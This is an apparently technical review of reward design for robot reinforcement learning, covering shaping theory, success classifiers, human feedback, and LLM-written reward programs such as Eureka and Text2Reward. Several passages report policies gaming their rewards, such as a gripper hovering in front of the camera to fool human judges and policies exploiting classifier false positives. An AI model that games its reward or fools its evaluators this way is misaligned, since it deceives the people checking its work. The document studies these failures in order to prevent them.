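Adding rewards to guide a learner towards a goal is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of it never changes which policies are optimal. The engineer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds the following reward whenever the state changes from s to s′:

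F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This works because the terms cancel. Over an episode that starts in s_0 and ends in s_T, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If Φ is 0 at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s_0) remains. No action can affect this number, so the added rewards shift the return of every policy by the same amount.

For the drawer, let the task reward be 1 for opening it fully, with Φ = x/200 and γ = 1. A policy that stops at 195 mm gains 0.975 on the way and nothing while it waits. It loses the 0.975 when the episode ends and the potential drops to 0, so its total is 0. A policy that opens the drawer fully has a total of 1. Repeatedly opening and closing the drawer also earns nothing, because each closing loses what the opening gained.

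Ng and colleagues also showed that the condition is necessary, because any other added reward can make the optimal policy worse in some decision process, although it may be harmless in a particular one. They traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that break the condition, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. Wiewiora later proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, such shaping has the same effect as starting with different predictions of the return, so a good potential is a good initial estimate of the value function.

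Most practical shaping falls outside the theorem. Engineers usually reward the robot at every step for being near the handle, whereas the theorem allows only rewards for getting nearer. They also penalize force or jerky motion in order to change the optimal policy, because they prefer a gentle robot to a slightly faster one. The theorem's guarantee covers only optimal policies, so it doesn't ensure that a half-trained policy will perform well or that learning will be fast.

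### The flipped brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When the arm received a reward only for stacked bricks, it never learned the full task, because random movements almost never produce a stack. Popov and colleagues therefore paid for the stages in between:

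| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Gripper approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| First brick held, approaching the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

With rewards only for reaching, grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp but not to stack. It learned the whole task from the normal starting position only when the reward also rose smoothly with progress.

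Designing these terms produced several failures. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Retellings usually identify this point as the underside, which rises when the brick turns upside down. In another, the arm held the first brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began, the same problem as with the drawer at 195 mm. A DeepMind post on such cases attributes them to a misspecified task and not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, which scored highly on a reward that differed from what the designers wanted.

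Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid shaping. They started each episode at a random point along a successful stacking motion, so the arm was often already close to the goal. The plain reward for stacked bricks was then enough, and training took 1 million steps, compared with up to 10 million for shaping from the normal start. But someone first has to provide those successful motions, by demonstration or with a controller that can already do the task.

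### How experts choose the numbers

Engineers mostly find reward weights by trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. They also gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to solve a small simulated problem. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

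A reward given only for not being hungry would have worked with every available algorithm. But 97% of participants shaped their rewards, and 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one arrangement of food and water, the best policy under that function did not achieve the best possible result on the real goal.

One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. Most participants (83%) considered how good each state was, while only 30% noted how rewards accumulate over time. Booth and colleagues identify this way of thinking as the main cause of invalid rewards.

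Participants also overfitted their rewards to particular algorithms. Of the 22 participants in this analysis, 15 had tried and abandoned a reward function that, with at least one standard algorithm, did substantially better than their final choice. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed. Changing only the discount factor or the learning rate produced a nearly unrelated ranking, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. This casts doubt on comparisons in which researchers tune a reward with their own algorithm and then test a competing algorithm on it.

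The study covers one grid world, and most participants were students who had an hour. Robotics engineers have more time to watch the resulting behaviour and correct it. But a robot's reward often has more terms than the four numbers in the grid's reward, and these terms interact with the physics.

### Measuring the state of a real scene

A reward formula for a real robot needs measurements, and a new task may require new equipment to take them. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists equipment that earlier experiments used: thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to determine the state of a door.

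Sometimes the reward can be computed from the robot's joint sensors alone. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) used *SERL*, their open-source software package for training real robots, to train an arm to insert a component into a circuit board. They computed the reward from the position of the hand, assuming that the gripper held the part rigidly.

This shortcut fails when the object can move independently of the hand. Singh and colleagues tried it for draping a cloth over a box, penalizing the hand's distance from its final position. The hand moved straight to that position without draping the cloth over the box.

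### A person who judges each attempt

People can tell at a glance whether a cloth is draped correctly. *eRLT* (2026) trains a small policy on top of a frozen VLA. People decided whether a USB plug or a ribbon cable was in its connector, and the robot received a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. RECAP and the RL-token method also rely on human success labels. In 2019, Singh and colleagues considered it impractical to label every episode by hand because reinforcement learning needed too many episodes. Hand labeling is now practical for methods that learn from a few hundred episodes, especially if someone is already there to reset the scene.

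However, human judges can be wrong if they don't see enough. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes joint work with DeepMind that trained policies on a reward learned from people's preferences between pairs of short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp on video, so training reinforced it. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

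The same work shows why human judgement is still useful. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward formula that multiplies the backward roll by a factor that depends on height and other quantities. The formula worked too, but OpenAI found the resulting flip far less elegant. In the accompanying paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues report that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the learned reward covered the rest.

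### Success classifiers and how policies fool them

A success classifier also lets a few human judgements cover many attempts. A person collects images of the finished and unfinished task, and a network learns from them to estimate the probability p that an image shows success. The robot then receives log p as its reward, or 1 when p exceeds a threshold. But reinforcement learning tends to steer the policy towards whatever scores highly, including situations that were missing from the training images and that the network wrongly scores as successes.

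*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that keeps training the classifier while the policy learns. The person provides only examples of success. After each round of practice, the situations the policy visited serve as examples of failure, so a false positive soon loses its high score. The policy's real successes are also labeled as failures, but they still score higher than actual failures because they resemble the person's examples of success.

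Fu and colleagues tested VICE on a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal. The object's average final distance from the goal was 0.25 with a classifier trained only once, 0.17 with the true yes-or-no success signal, and 0.09 with VICE. VICE probably did better than the true signal because its score rises gradually as the object approaches the goal, which guides the learner. It roughly matched a hand-written reward that penalizes the object's distance from the goal plus a fifth of its distance from the arm, but computing that reward requires knowing where the object is. In a simple maze, the true signal did better than VICE. Across the tasks, VICE used between 500 and 10,000 examples of success.

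Singh and colleagues reduced this to 80 images per task by also letting the robot ask questions during training. At fixed intervals, the system shows a person the recent image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success, and the person answers yes or no. Asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain worked less well, since a policy exploits false positives, and these have high scores by definition. Singh and colleagues tested each part of the method on a real arm, with 10 trials per result:

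| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | Questions only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The combined method needed 25 to 75 answers and between 1.5 and 4 hours of practice per task.

### SERL and HIL-SERL

Later systems returned to classifiers trained before practice begins. SERL used one to route a cable into a clip and another to move an object between two bins. With 20 demonstrations per task, the policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts. Training took 31 minutes for the cable and 105 minutes for the bins, where the robot also learned a second policy to put the object back. The circuit-board task, which used a hand-written reward, took 20 minutes.

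*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended SERL to harder tasks with HIL-SERL, a system that lets a person take over the controls during practice. For each task, an operator first steers the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier trained on these images is usually more than 95% accurate, and the operator can add examples where it makes mistakes. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and corrects the robot as it practises, less often as the policy improves.

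These corrections go into the critic's training data, unlike the takeovers in RECAP, which the policy simply imitates. The critic can therefore learn to rate the robot's own movements above the operator's when the robot's lead to success sooner. Luo and colleagues warn operators not to keep finishing the task for the robot, because this makes the critic overestimate how well the policy is doing.

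| Task | Training time | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Time per attempt: imitation | Time per attempt: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Mount a car dashboard part | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Grasp and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
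| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

For these tasks, the imitation policies were trained on the same number of episodes and a comparable number of corrections. HIL-SERL also reached 100% on the other tasks, which included whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Each result comes from 100 attempts, except for assembling the complete IKEA shelf, which was attempted 10 times. After 100 successes in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, but the gap to imitation is far too large to be chance.

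The classifier's signal was not enough by itself. On the three tasks where Luo and colleagues removed both demonstrations and corrections, the success rate was 0%. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 48% for the memory card, 0% for the dashboard and 100% for flipping an object in a pan.

Human help may also explain why a classifier trained in advance worked here after failing in the experiments by Singh and colleagues. Demonstrations and corrections keep the policy near situations covered by the classifier's training data, and the operator can add images of any false positives. High accuracy on individual frames would not be enough by itself, because a classifier that wrongly reported success on 5% of frames, independently of each other, would have a 99% chance of triggering at least one false success in a 100-frame attempt. False positives must therefore be much rarer than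 5% on most frames that don't show success, or concentrated in a few situations where the operator can correct them with new images.

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that success classifiers trained in advance agreed poorly with human judgements after the lighting changed. Its own classifier keeps learning while the robot practises. It learns what success looks like only from examples that a person has confirmed, so it cannot reinforce its own false positives. The robot receives a reward only after the classifier reports success with high confidence on several consecutive frames. After each change of scene, the classifier's agreement with the human confirmations recovered. The classifier is biased towards missing real successes, because any success that nobody confirms counts as a weak example of failure. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues accept this bias because a false success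 ends the attempt and corrupts what the critic learns.

### Where hand-made rewards still make sense

Researchers were still using these methods in late 2026. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several recent systems that fine-tune VLAs with human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning. It criticises this work for using reinforcement learning for the whole task and for neglecting robustness to visual changes.

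The experiments in *eRLT* show the conditions that suit a hand-made reward. The sockets are fixed to the table, the plug is already in the gripper, an attempt lasts about 20 seconds, and anyone can see whether the plug is in. In such a setting, the reward can be more precise than almost any general-purpose judge, and people can check it. An engineer can calculate the reward for hovering before training starts, and an operator can review a classifier's false positives.

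A single reward often takes little work to make. If collecting images for a classifier takes five minutes per task, a thousand tasks would take about 83 hours. The larger problem is that each classifier is specific to particular objects, camera positions and lighting, so people have to start again when any of these change. Formulas avoid some of this, but they need the state of the scene, and few homes will install the sensors that a factory can use to measure it. Hand-made rewards therefore suit a robot that will repeat one insertion thousands of times much better than a household robot that gets a new instruction every few minutes.

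## Reward functions written by a language model

A large language model can write a new reward function for every instruction, so nobody has to collect images or derive a formula for each task. It receives the instruction and a list of variables, such as the position of the gripper and how far a drawer is open, and returns a short program that computes a reward from them. A separate optimiser, either reinforcement learning or model predictive control, then chooses the robot's actions by searching for ones that score highly under the program.

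An LLM can also do other jobs for a robot that has to open a drawer:

| Job of the LLM | What it produces | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A list of skills the robot already has: approach, grasp, pull | Before or during the attempt |
| Writer of control code | A program of movement commands: move the hand to the handle, close it | Before the attempt |
| Judge | A score for what the robot did | For every attempt |
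| Writer of reward functions | A program that computes a score from the hand's position and the drawer's opening | Before training or planning |

*D&A* (2026) uses a VLM as a judge to score videos of robots. A judge must run again for each new attempt, but a reward program runs without the LLM that wrote it, so it is fast enough for model predictive control (MPC).

In 2023, several groups published methods that use a language model to write reward functions. For example, *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (Perez, Proux and Roux, 2023) turns a description of a manipulation task into a reward function and a second function that generates goals to practise on.

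### Why rewards might be the right interface

Yu and colleagues base their case for having an LLM write rewards on three premises. First, people usually describe the outcome they want, such as a robot standing up, rather than the commands that produce it, such as a torque of 15 newton-metres at the hip. Second, LLM training data includes a lot of text about movement but little data on low-level robot commands, which also differ between robots. Third, reward functions consist of separate terms that an LLM can combine in new ways. If all three premises are true, an LLM should translate instructions into rewards more reliably than into commands.

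Instructions mostly describe outcomes, but often incompletely. When Yu and colleagues asked a simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk, they had to explain that it should walk backward while its feet swing as if it were walking forward. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, told a similar robot to lie down without specifying which way up, and a user had to correct the result. Some requests, such as "walk gracefully", are hard to express as outcomes.

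The premise about low-level commands has weakened since 2023. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots directly and succeeded in 472 of 2,100 trials, or 22%. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tested the same model on three levels of physical interaction, with three trials per task. Its success rate fell with each level, and it never completed a task at the highest level, either in simulation or on a real robot. A current LLM can therefore sometimes control a robot without a reward function, but it fails often enough that optimising a policy against a reward is still useful.

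Modular reward functions work for simple tasks. Xie and colleagues removed all the if-else conditions from reward functions written by experts, leaving a plain sum of terms. These sums still worked for lifting a cube, moving a cube to a goal and turning a faucet, but not for three harder tasks. A likely reason is that a term that helps at one stage can interfere with the next. For example, a reward for holding a cube discourages the robot from letting go of it once it is stacked.

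### Language to Rewards

The system that Yu and colleagues built in 2023 uses GPT-4 in two steps. First, the "motion descriptor" fills in a template to expand the instruction into a detailed description of the movement. The template for the four-legged robot has blanks for the torso's height and tilt, the direction of travel, and the position and rhythm of each foot. The prompt also includes facts about the robot, such as the height of its torso, which is about 0.3 metres when it stands on four feet and 0.65 metres when upright on two.

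In the second step, the "reward coder" translates this description into calls to a fixed set of functions. Its prompt lists the functions and shows what an answer should look like, but doesn't include a solution to the task. Together, the calls define the reward

R(s, a) = −Σ_i w_i · n_i( r_i(s, a, ψ_i) )

Each r_i is a residual, a quantity that reaches 0 when one part of the task is done. It has parameters ψ_i, such as a target height, and a weight w_i. The function n_i turns the residual into a penalty that is lowest at 0, and in these experiments it squares the residual. People wrote the residuals and chose default weights that give the terms similar magnitudes. The LLM selects the terms and sets their targets, and it can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero.

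For "open the drawer", the system produced two terms. With the default weights, they work out as follows:

| Part of the task | Function call | Term in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The palm should be close to the drawer handle | `set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")` | −5 × (distance in metres)² |
| The drawer should be open | `set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)` | −10 × (opening − 1)², where 0 is closed and 1 is open |

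If the hand is 40 cm from the handle and the drawer is closed, the reward is −0.8 − 10 = −10.8. Moving the hand to the handle raises the reward to −10, opening the drawer halfway raises it to −2.5, and opening it fully raises it to 0. MuJoCo MPC then uses random sampling to plan with this reward.

When Yu and colleagues removed the motion descriptor and gave the instruction straight to the reward coder, the LLM often left out the term for the palm. Without that term, every plan that leaves the drawer closed scores −10, so the planner can't favor plans that bring the hand closer. Without the descriptor, the system solved some tasks but failed on those that required more reasoning.

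Yu and colleagues tested the full system on 17 simulated tasks. Nine tasks, such as rolling over or facing the sunrise, were for the four-legged robot, and eight, such as flipping an object, were for an arm with a five-fingered hand. For each task, GPT-4 wrote 10 reward programs, and MPC ran each one 50 times. The baseline was Code as Policies, in which the LLM writes control code that calls existing movement commands. The reward-based system had a clearly higher success rate on 11 tasks and a similar one on the other six. It reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for the baseline. Given the right reward, MPC succeeded almost every time on most tasks, but it was less consistent at standing on two legs or setting a banana upright.

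The size of this gap depends on the commands available to the baseline, which had three for each robot. For the hand, these were moving the palm, opening the hand and closing it. A larger library would probably have helped the baseline, but someone would have had to build it, and avoiding that work is one of the main reasons to use rewards.

The system also pushed and grasped objects with a real arm, although Yu and colleagues gave no success rates. An object detector and a depth camera estimated where the objects were, and a printed marker located the table. Because MPC tends to find movements too fast for real hardware, the researchers added a hand-written term that penalises high speeds.

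### Text2Reward

Because Yu and colleagues fixed the reward terms in advance, their LLM couldn't write rewards that change over time. Xie and colleagues let GPT-4 write any Python code. Their prompt describes the environment as a set of classes. For example, a cube has a position and a velocity, and the robot has a function that checks whether it is holding a given object. The prompt can also include one worked example, taken from the most similar task in a library of verified rewards.

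When given an example, GPT-4 tended to write rewards with clear stages. Its program for lifting a cube rewards the gripper for approaching, adds 1 for a successful grasp, and rewards height only while the grasp holds. Without an example, it usually just added the terms together. Examples could also cause errors. In one door-opening task, the reward function written with an example left out the reward for moving the door.

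Xie and colleagues trained policies with PPO or SAC on 17 simulated manipulation tasks. On 13 of them, the generated rewards roughly matched or beat expert-written rewards in both final success rate and learning speed. The researchers had tuned the learning algorithms for the expert rewards and used the same settings for the generated ones, so the comparison probably favours the expert rewards. Six locomotion tasks, including a backflip, had no expert rewards for comparison. The researchers judged from videos that the policies succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts on these tasks.

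A person can also watch the trained robot and comment on what it did wrong. In one task, the robot had to stack one cube on another but never let go of the cube. After the person pointed this out, GPT-4 added a reward for releasing the cube once it was in place. The next policy succeeded only sometimes, so the person asked for a denser reward. Over these two rounds, the success rate rose from 0 to nearly 100% when the initial code had been written with an example, but it rose much less without one. The researchers gave this feedback after seeing only the videos and learning curves, and other users might give less helpful advice.

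Text2Reward reduces the work for each task, but an expert still has to describe each environment in Python. To pick up and stack cubes with a real robot, Xie and colleagues also needed a depth camera to estimate where the cubes were.

### Rewards over visual keypoints

*A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation* (Patel, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced iterative keypoint rewards, which are used in a simulation built from a real scene. A person films each movable object from all sides, and software turns the video into a 3D model that can be reused in other scenes. The system then marks numbered keypoints on the objects, such as the ends of a shoe, and gives a photo with these numbers to a VLM, GPT-4o, which writes code to calculate where the keypoints of one object should end up.

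For example, to place a left shoe beside a right one, the code can put the left shoe's toe 10 cm to the left of the right shoe's toe, and its heel 10 cm to the left of the right shoe's heel. These two points determine where the shoe should be and which way it should face, so the VLM never has to calculate an angle.

The VLM's code sets only these targets. The reward always has the same five terms: the gripper's distance from the object, movement of the keypoints in the right direction, their distance from the targets, a bonus for staying near the targets, and a penalty for mistakes such as dropping the object. PPO takes about five minutes to train a policy on this reward in the simulated scene, and the real robot executes the policy. The VLM then uses a new photo to write the next target or report that the task is finished.

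Patel and colleagues compared keypoints with the more usual way of specifying a target, a position and three rotation angles. These are the averages over four tasks with shoes and books:

| Who set the target | Format | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Keypoints | 89% | 31 of 40 |
| Person | Position and angles | 89% | 30 of 40 |
| VLM | Keypoints | 76% | 26 of 40 |
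| VLM | Position and angles | 32% | 10 of 40 |

When a person set the targets, keypoints and angles worked equally well, so the optimiser can evidently use either. The VLM did far worse with angles than with keypoints, and succeeded with angles only in simple cases where the object didn't need to turn. Even with keypoints, it sometimes chose the wrong ones or aligned an object by only one of its four keypoints.

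Looking at the scene again after each step helps with longer tasks. In one such task, the robot had to push a box aside and then place two shoes on a rack. In 10 attempts, it completed the first step 8 times, the first two steps 5 times and all three steps 4 times. VoxPoser's counts were 5, 1 and 0. In VoxPoser, an LLM writes code that marks which regions a motion planner should seek or avoid, but the system doesn't revise this plan as it goes. Patel and colleagues make the same criticism of ReKep, an earlier system that expresses tasks as constraints between keypoints.

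Keypoints let researchers use generated rewards without an existing simulation of the scene, but only for rigid objects that someone has filmed. In the experiments, the robot moved only one object at a time. Cloth would be much harder, since a few points don't determine its shape.

### How single-pass rewards fail

The most visible failure is code that doesn't run. Xie and colleagues checked 200 programs written by GPT-4 and found errors in 13 of the 100 written without an example and 10 of the 100 written with one. The most common error was using a variable that belonged to a different object or didn't exist. Sending the error messages back to GPT-4 reduced the error rate to almost zero.

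A reward function with the wrong units or signs can run without producing an error message. In the system by Yu and colleagues, the motion description gives angles in degrees, while the reward functions expect radians. If the LLM failed to convert "roll by 180 degrees", the program would still run, but the target would be 180 radians, or more than 28 full turns. In the backflip reward from Xie and colleagues, the term for flipping drops the sign of a joint's rotation speed by taking its absolute value, so rotation in either direction earns the same reward. All 100 test attempts still counted as backflips, so a flawed reward can sometimes produce the right behaviour.

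Terms in a reward function can also work against each other. One of GPT-4's rewards for opening a cabinet door subtracts 0.4 times the gripper's distance from the handle and 0.4 times the remaining opening, and adds 1 whenever the handle is still. The bonus makes sense once the door is open, but the robot also earns it while the door is closed. Suppose the gripper is at the handle and the door has to turn by 1 radian. Ignoring a small penalty for large actions, the robot earns 0.6 per step by waiting, for a discounted total of 12 with γ = 0.95. It earns only about 10.1 by opening the door in 10 steps, because it loses the bonus while the door moves.

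Policies trained on generated rewards for this task still opened the door, possibly because the simulator counts slow movement as standing still. A robot that takes 40 steps and keeps the bonus throughout earns about 15.3. Whether the reward works may therefore depend on a speed threshold that isn't in the reward code.

A reward can also be sensible by itself but impossible to learn from if it doesn't fit the states, actions and conditions for ending an episode, even when the code runs (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026). For example, if a robot should walk in a fixed direction but the reward measures its speed in whatever direction it is facing, it can turn around and earn just as much by walking the wrong way. *LLMs as MDP Designers* uses a series of LLM agents to define the goal, variables and constraints before writing the reward, with checks for problems such as inconsistent units. In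 simulation, this produced working policies more often than having one LLM write everything at once.

Reward functions limited to fixed terms can't express some tasks. When Xie and colleagues adapted the format of *Language to Rewards* to reinforcement learning, it couldn't handle objects such as an office chair, whose shape a single point doesn't capture. But an LLM with free access to the simulator may pick variables that are only loosely related to success. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) uses a causal model to filter the variables, and tests the approach on 20 tasks for a simulated hand.

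Adding a generated reward can make an agent perform worse. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, write extra rewards for agents in simple grid worlds. In a world with lava to avoid, agents reached the goal 64% of the time with only the original sparse reward and 38% with the generated rewards added. The two most common problems were misunderstood variables and "reward flooding", in which an agent can collect so much reward along the way that finishing the task hardly matters. Listing such mistakes in the prompt produced much of the improvement gained by repeatedly revising the code.

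The results also varied widely between programs written from the same prompt. In a grid-world task where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, the success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across reward functions, but only 0.3 points across training runs with the same function. Randomness in training mattered more in the robot simulations that Wang and colleagues tested. But where results vary this much between programs, a single program is weak evidence of how well the LLM can do, and finding out whether that program is good requires training a policy.

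## Searching over generated reward functions

Generated reward programs vary widely in quality, so one remedy is to generate many, train a policy on each, and keep the program whose policy does the task best.

The search compares candidate reward programs using a separate score, the fitness function, which is computed the same way for every candidate. It can't compare them by the rewards their policies earn, because a program could then win just by multiplying every reward by 1,000.

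### The reward design problem

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, adapt their definition of the problem from a 2010 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. It has four parts:

- M, the world, which consists of the states, the actions and the way actions change the state
- ℛ, the set of possible reward functions
- A, a learning algorithm that takes a reward function R and returns the policy A(R) trained on it
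- F, the fitness function, which gives any policy a single number

The aim is to find the reward function R in ℛ that maximises F(A(R)). This involves two nested optimisations. In the inner one, an algorithm such as PPO adjusts a policy to maximise R, and in the outer one, the search adjusts R to maximise F. In this formulation, the only way to evaluate a reward function is to train a policy on it and measure the policy's fitness. As Booth and colleagues found, the result also depends on the learning algorithm.

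A robot could in principle train directly on F, but F is often too sparse to learn from. It only has to recognise success, so it can be much simpler than a reward that guides the robot there. These are some of the fitness functions in the benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used:

| Task | Fitness function |
|---|---|
| Make a humanoid run as fast as possible | Forward progress per step |
| Open a cabinet | 1 if the opening exceeds 0.39, otherwise 0 |
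| Turn an object in a robot hand to a target orientation | Number of targets reached in a row, each with a rotation error below 0.1 |
| Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | 1 if the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, otherwise 0 |

### How Eureka searches

Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built, uses GPT-4 to write the rewards and PPO to train the policies. One search works as follows:

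1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines the observations. GPT-4 receives this code, a short task description and some general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of each other.
3. PPO trains one policy on each program that runs, and the fitness function scores the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the program with the highest fitness, along with a text summary of its training run, and writes 16 new versions.
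5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the search has completed five rounds.

Eureka runs this search five times from scratch and keeps the best program from all five.

GPT-4 can read the names and formats of the available variables in the source code, so Eureka doesn't need the hand-written environment descriptions that Text2Reward requires or the fixed set of reward terms that Language to Rewards requires. Generating 16 programs at a time makes it likely that at least one will run. Even if 70% of programs crashed, the chance that all 16 would crash is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one program in the first round ran.

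The summary in step 4 is called the reward reflection. Each program has to return its individual terms as well as their total, and the reflection lists the fitness and the value of every term at regular points during training. The prompt also includes rules of thumb. GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop a term that hardly changes, and scale down a term that is much larger than the others.

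For example, one reward function for the running humanoid had a term for speed and a term for upright posture. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 235 while the posture term stayed between 3.0 and 3.3, so posture had almost no influence on the total. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energy use, and the fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

Eureka shows GPT-4 only the best program from the latest round. It also stores the best program overall, but if the third round's best program is worse than the second's, the fourth round still builds on the third's.

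### An edit that worked despite an error

In another example, a simulated hand has to turn an object to one target orientation after another. GPT-4's first program had a single term, where d measures the difference between the actual and the target orientation:

R = exp(−20d)

The reflection showed that this term levelled off at around 0.33 while the number of successes in a row rose to 9.29. GPT-4 concluded that the term was mostly adequate and added a penalty that was supposed to discourage fast rotation. With ω as the object's rotation speed, the new reward was

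R = exp(−20d) − p, where p = exp(−10(ω − 5)) if ω > 5, and p = 0 otherwise

The fitness of the next policy was 10.43, an improvement of 12%. But the minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty shrink as the object spins faster:

| Rotation speed ω | 4.9 | 5.01 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty p | 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

The object can spin at a speed of 6 with almost no penalty, and only speeds just above 5 are heavily penalized. The change may have helped for some other reason, or the second policy's score may be due to chance, since each score comes from a single training run. Selecting by fitness works even when GPT-4 explains its own code incorrectly, but an engineer who relies on that explanation will misunderstand the reward.

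### How much better than expert rewards?

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks come with the simulator Isaac Gym, and the other 20 involve two robot hands working together. For each task, they compared Eureka's reward function with the one written by the researchers who designed the benchmark. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

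The 83% seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 24 of 29 in total. The 52% is an average of normalised scores, where 0 is the result of training directly on the fitness function and 1 is the result of training on the human reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. This stops a few tasks from dominating the average (one reward for opening the cabinet scored 11.98), but it also means that any score below 0 counts as 0, however bad the failure.

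Eureka used PPO settings that had been tuned for the human rewards, which favoured the human rewards in the comparison. But Eureka's reward was the best of up to 400 candidates, selected with the same fitness function that later decided the comparison, while the human baseline was one existing formula per task. Each training run was also scored by its highest fitness among 10 checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training. This rule applied to every method, but it favours rewards whose training curves fluctuate, and Eureka's curves were less smooth on average. The results are good evidence that a large search can improve on a benchmark's default reward, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 writes better rewards than an expert who could also test 400 versions.

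Two rounds of 16 programs produced better rewards than 32 first attempts, so revising a good program was more useful than generating more new ones. When the reflection included only the fitness values and not the individual reward terms, the average score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. Rewards written by the weaker GPT-3.5 performed worse but still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks.

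Eureka can also start from a human reward instead of GPT-4's first attempt. This worked better than both the human reward and Eureka's usual result on every task where Ma and colleagues tried it. On the kettle task, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that engineers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

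In one Eureka demonstration, a simulated five-fingered hand learned to spin a pen many times in a row. Eureka first generated a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and PPO trained a policy on it. The policy then continued training with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. Policies trained on only one of these two stages couldn't complete a single spin. The success therefore depended on a training plan that people had designed, as well as on the generated reward.

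### What the search costs

Eureka runs five searches per environment, each with five rounds of 16 reward programs, for a total of 400 programs. It trains a separate policy for every program that executes, which means up to 11,600 policies across 29 environments. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, so one environment could require up to 40 GPU-days.

Such a search is practical only in a fast simulator. The quickest HIL-SERL task described earlier took an hour of practice on a real robot. Training 400 policies at that speed would take almost 17 days without a break, and someone would have to keep resetting the scene.

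One way to make the search more efficient is to learn more from each candidate. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a search that keeps the five best programs from all previous rounds. It also gives the language model three roles. The "Explorer" proposes unusual reward structures, the "Guardian" makes small changes that stabilise training, and the "Evolver" combines two good programs. Most candidates come from the Explorer in the early rounds and from the other two roles in the later ones.

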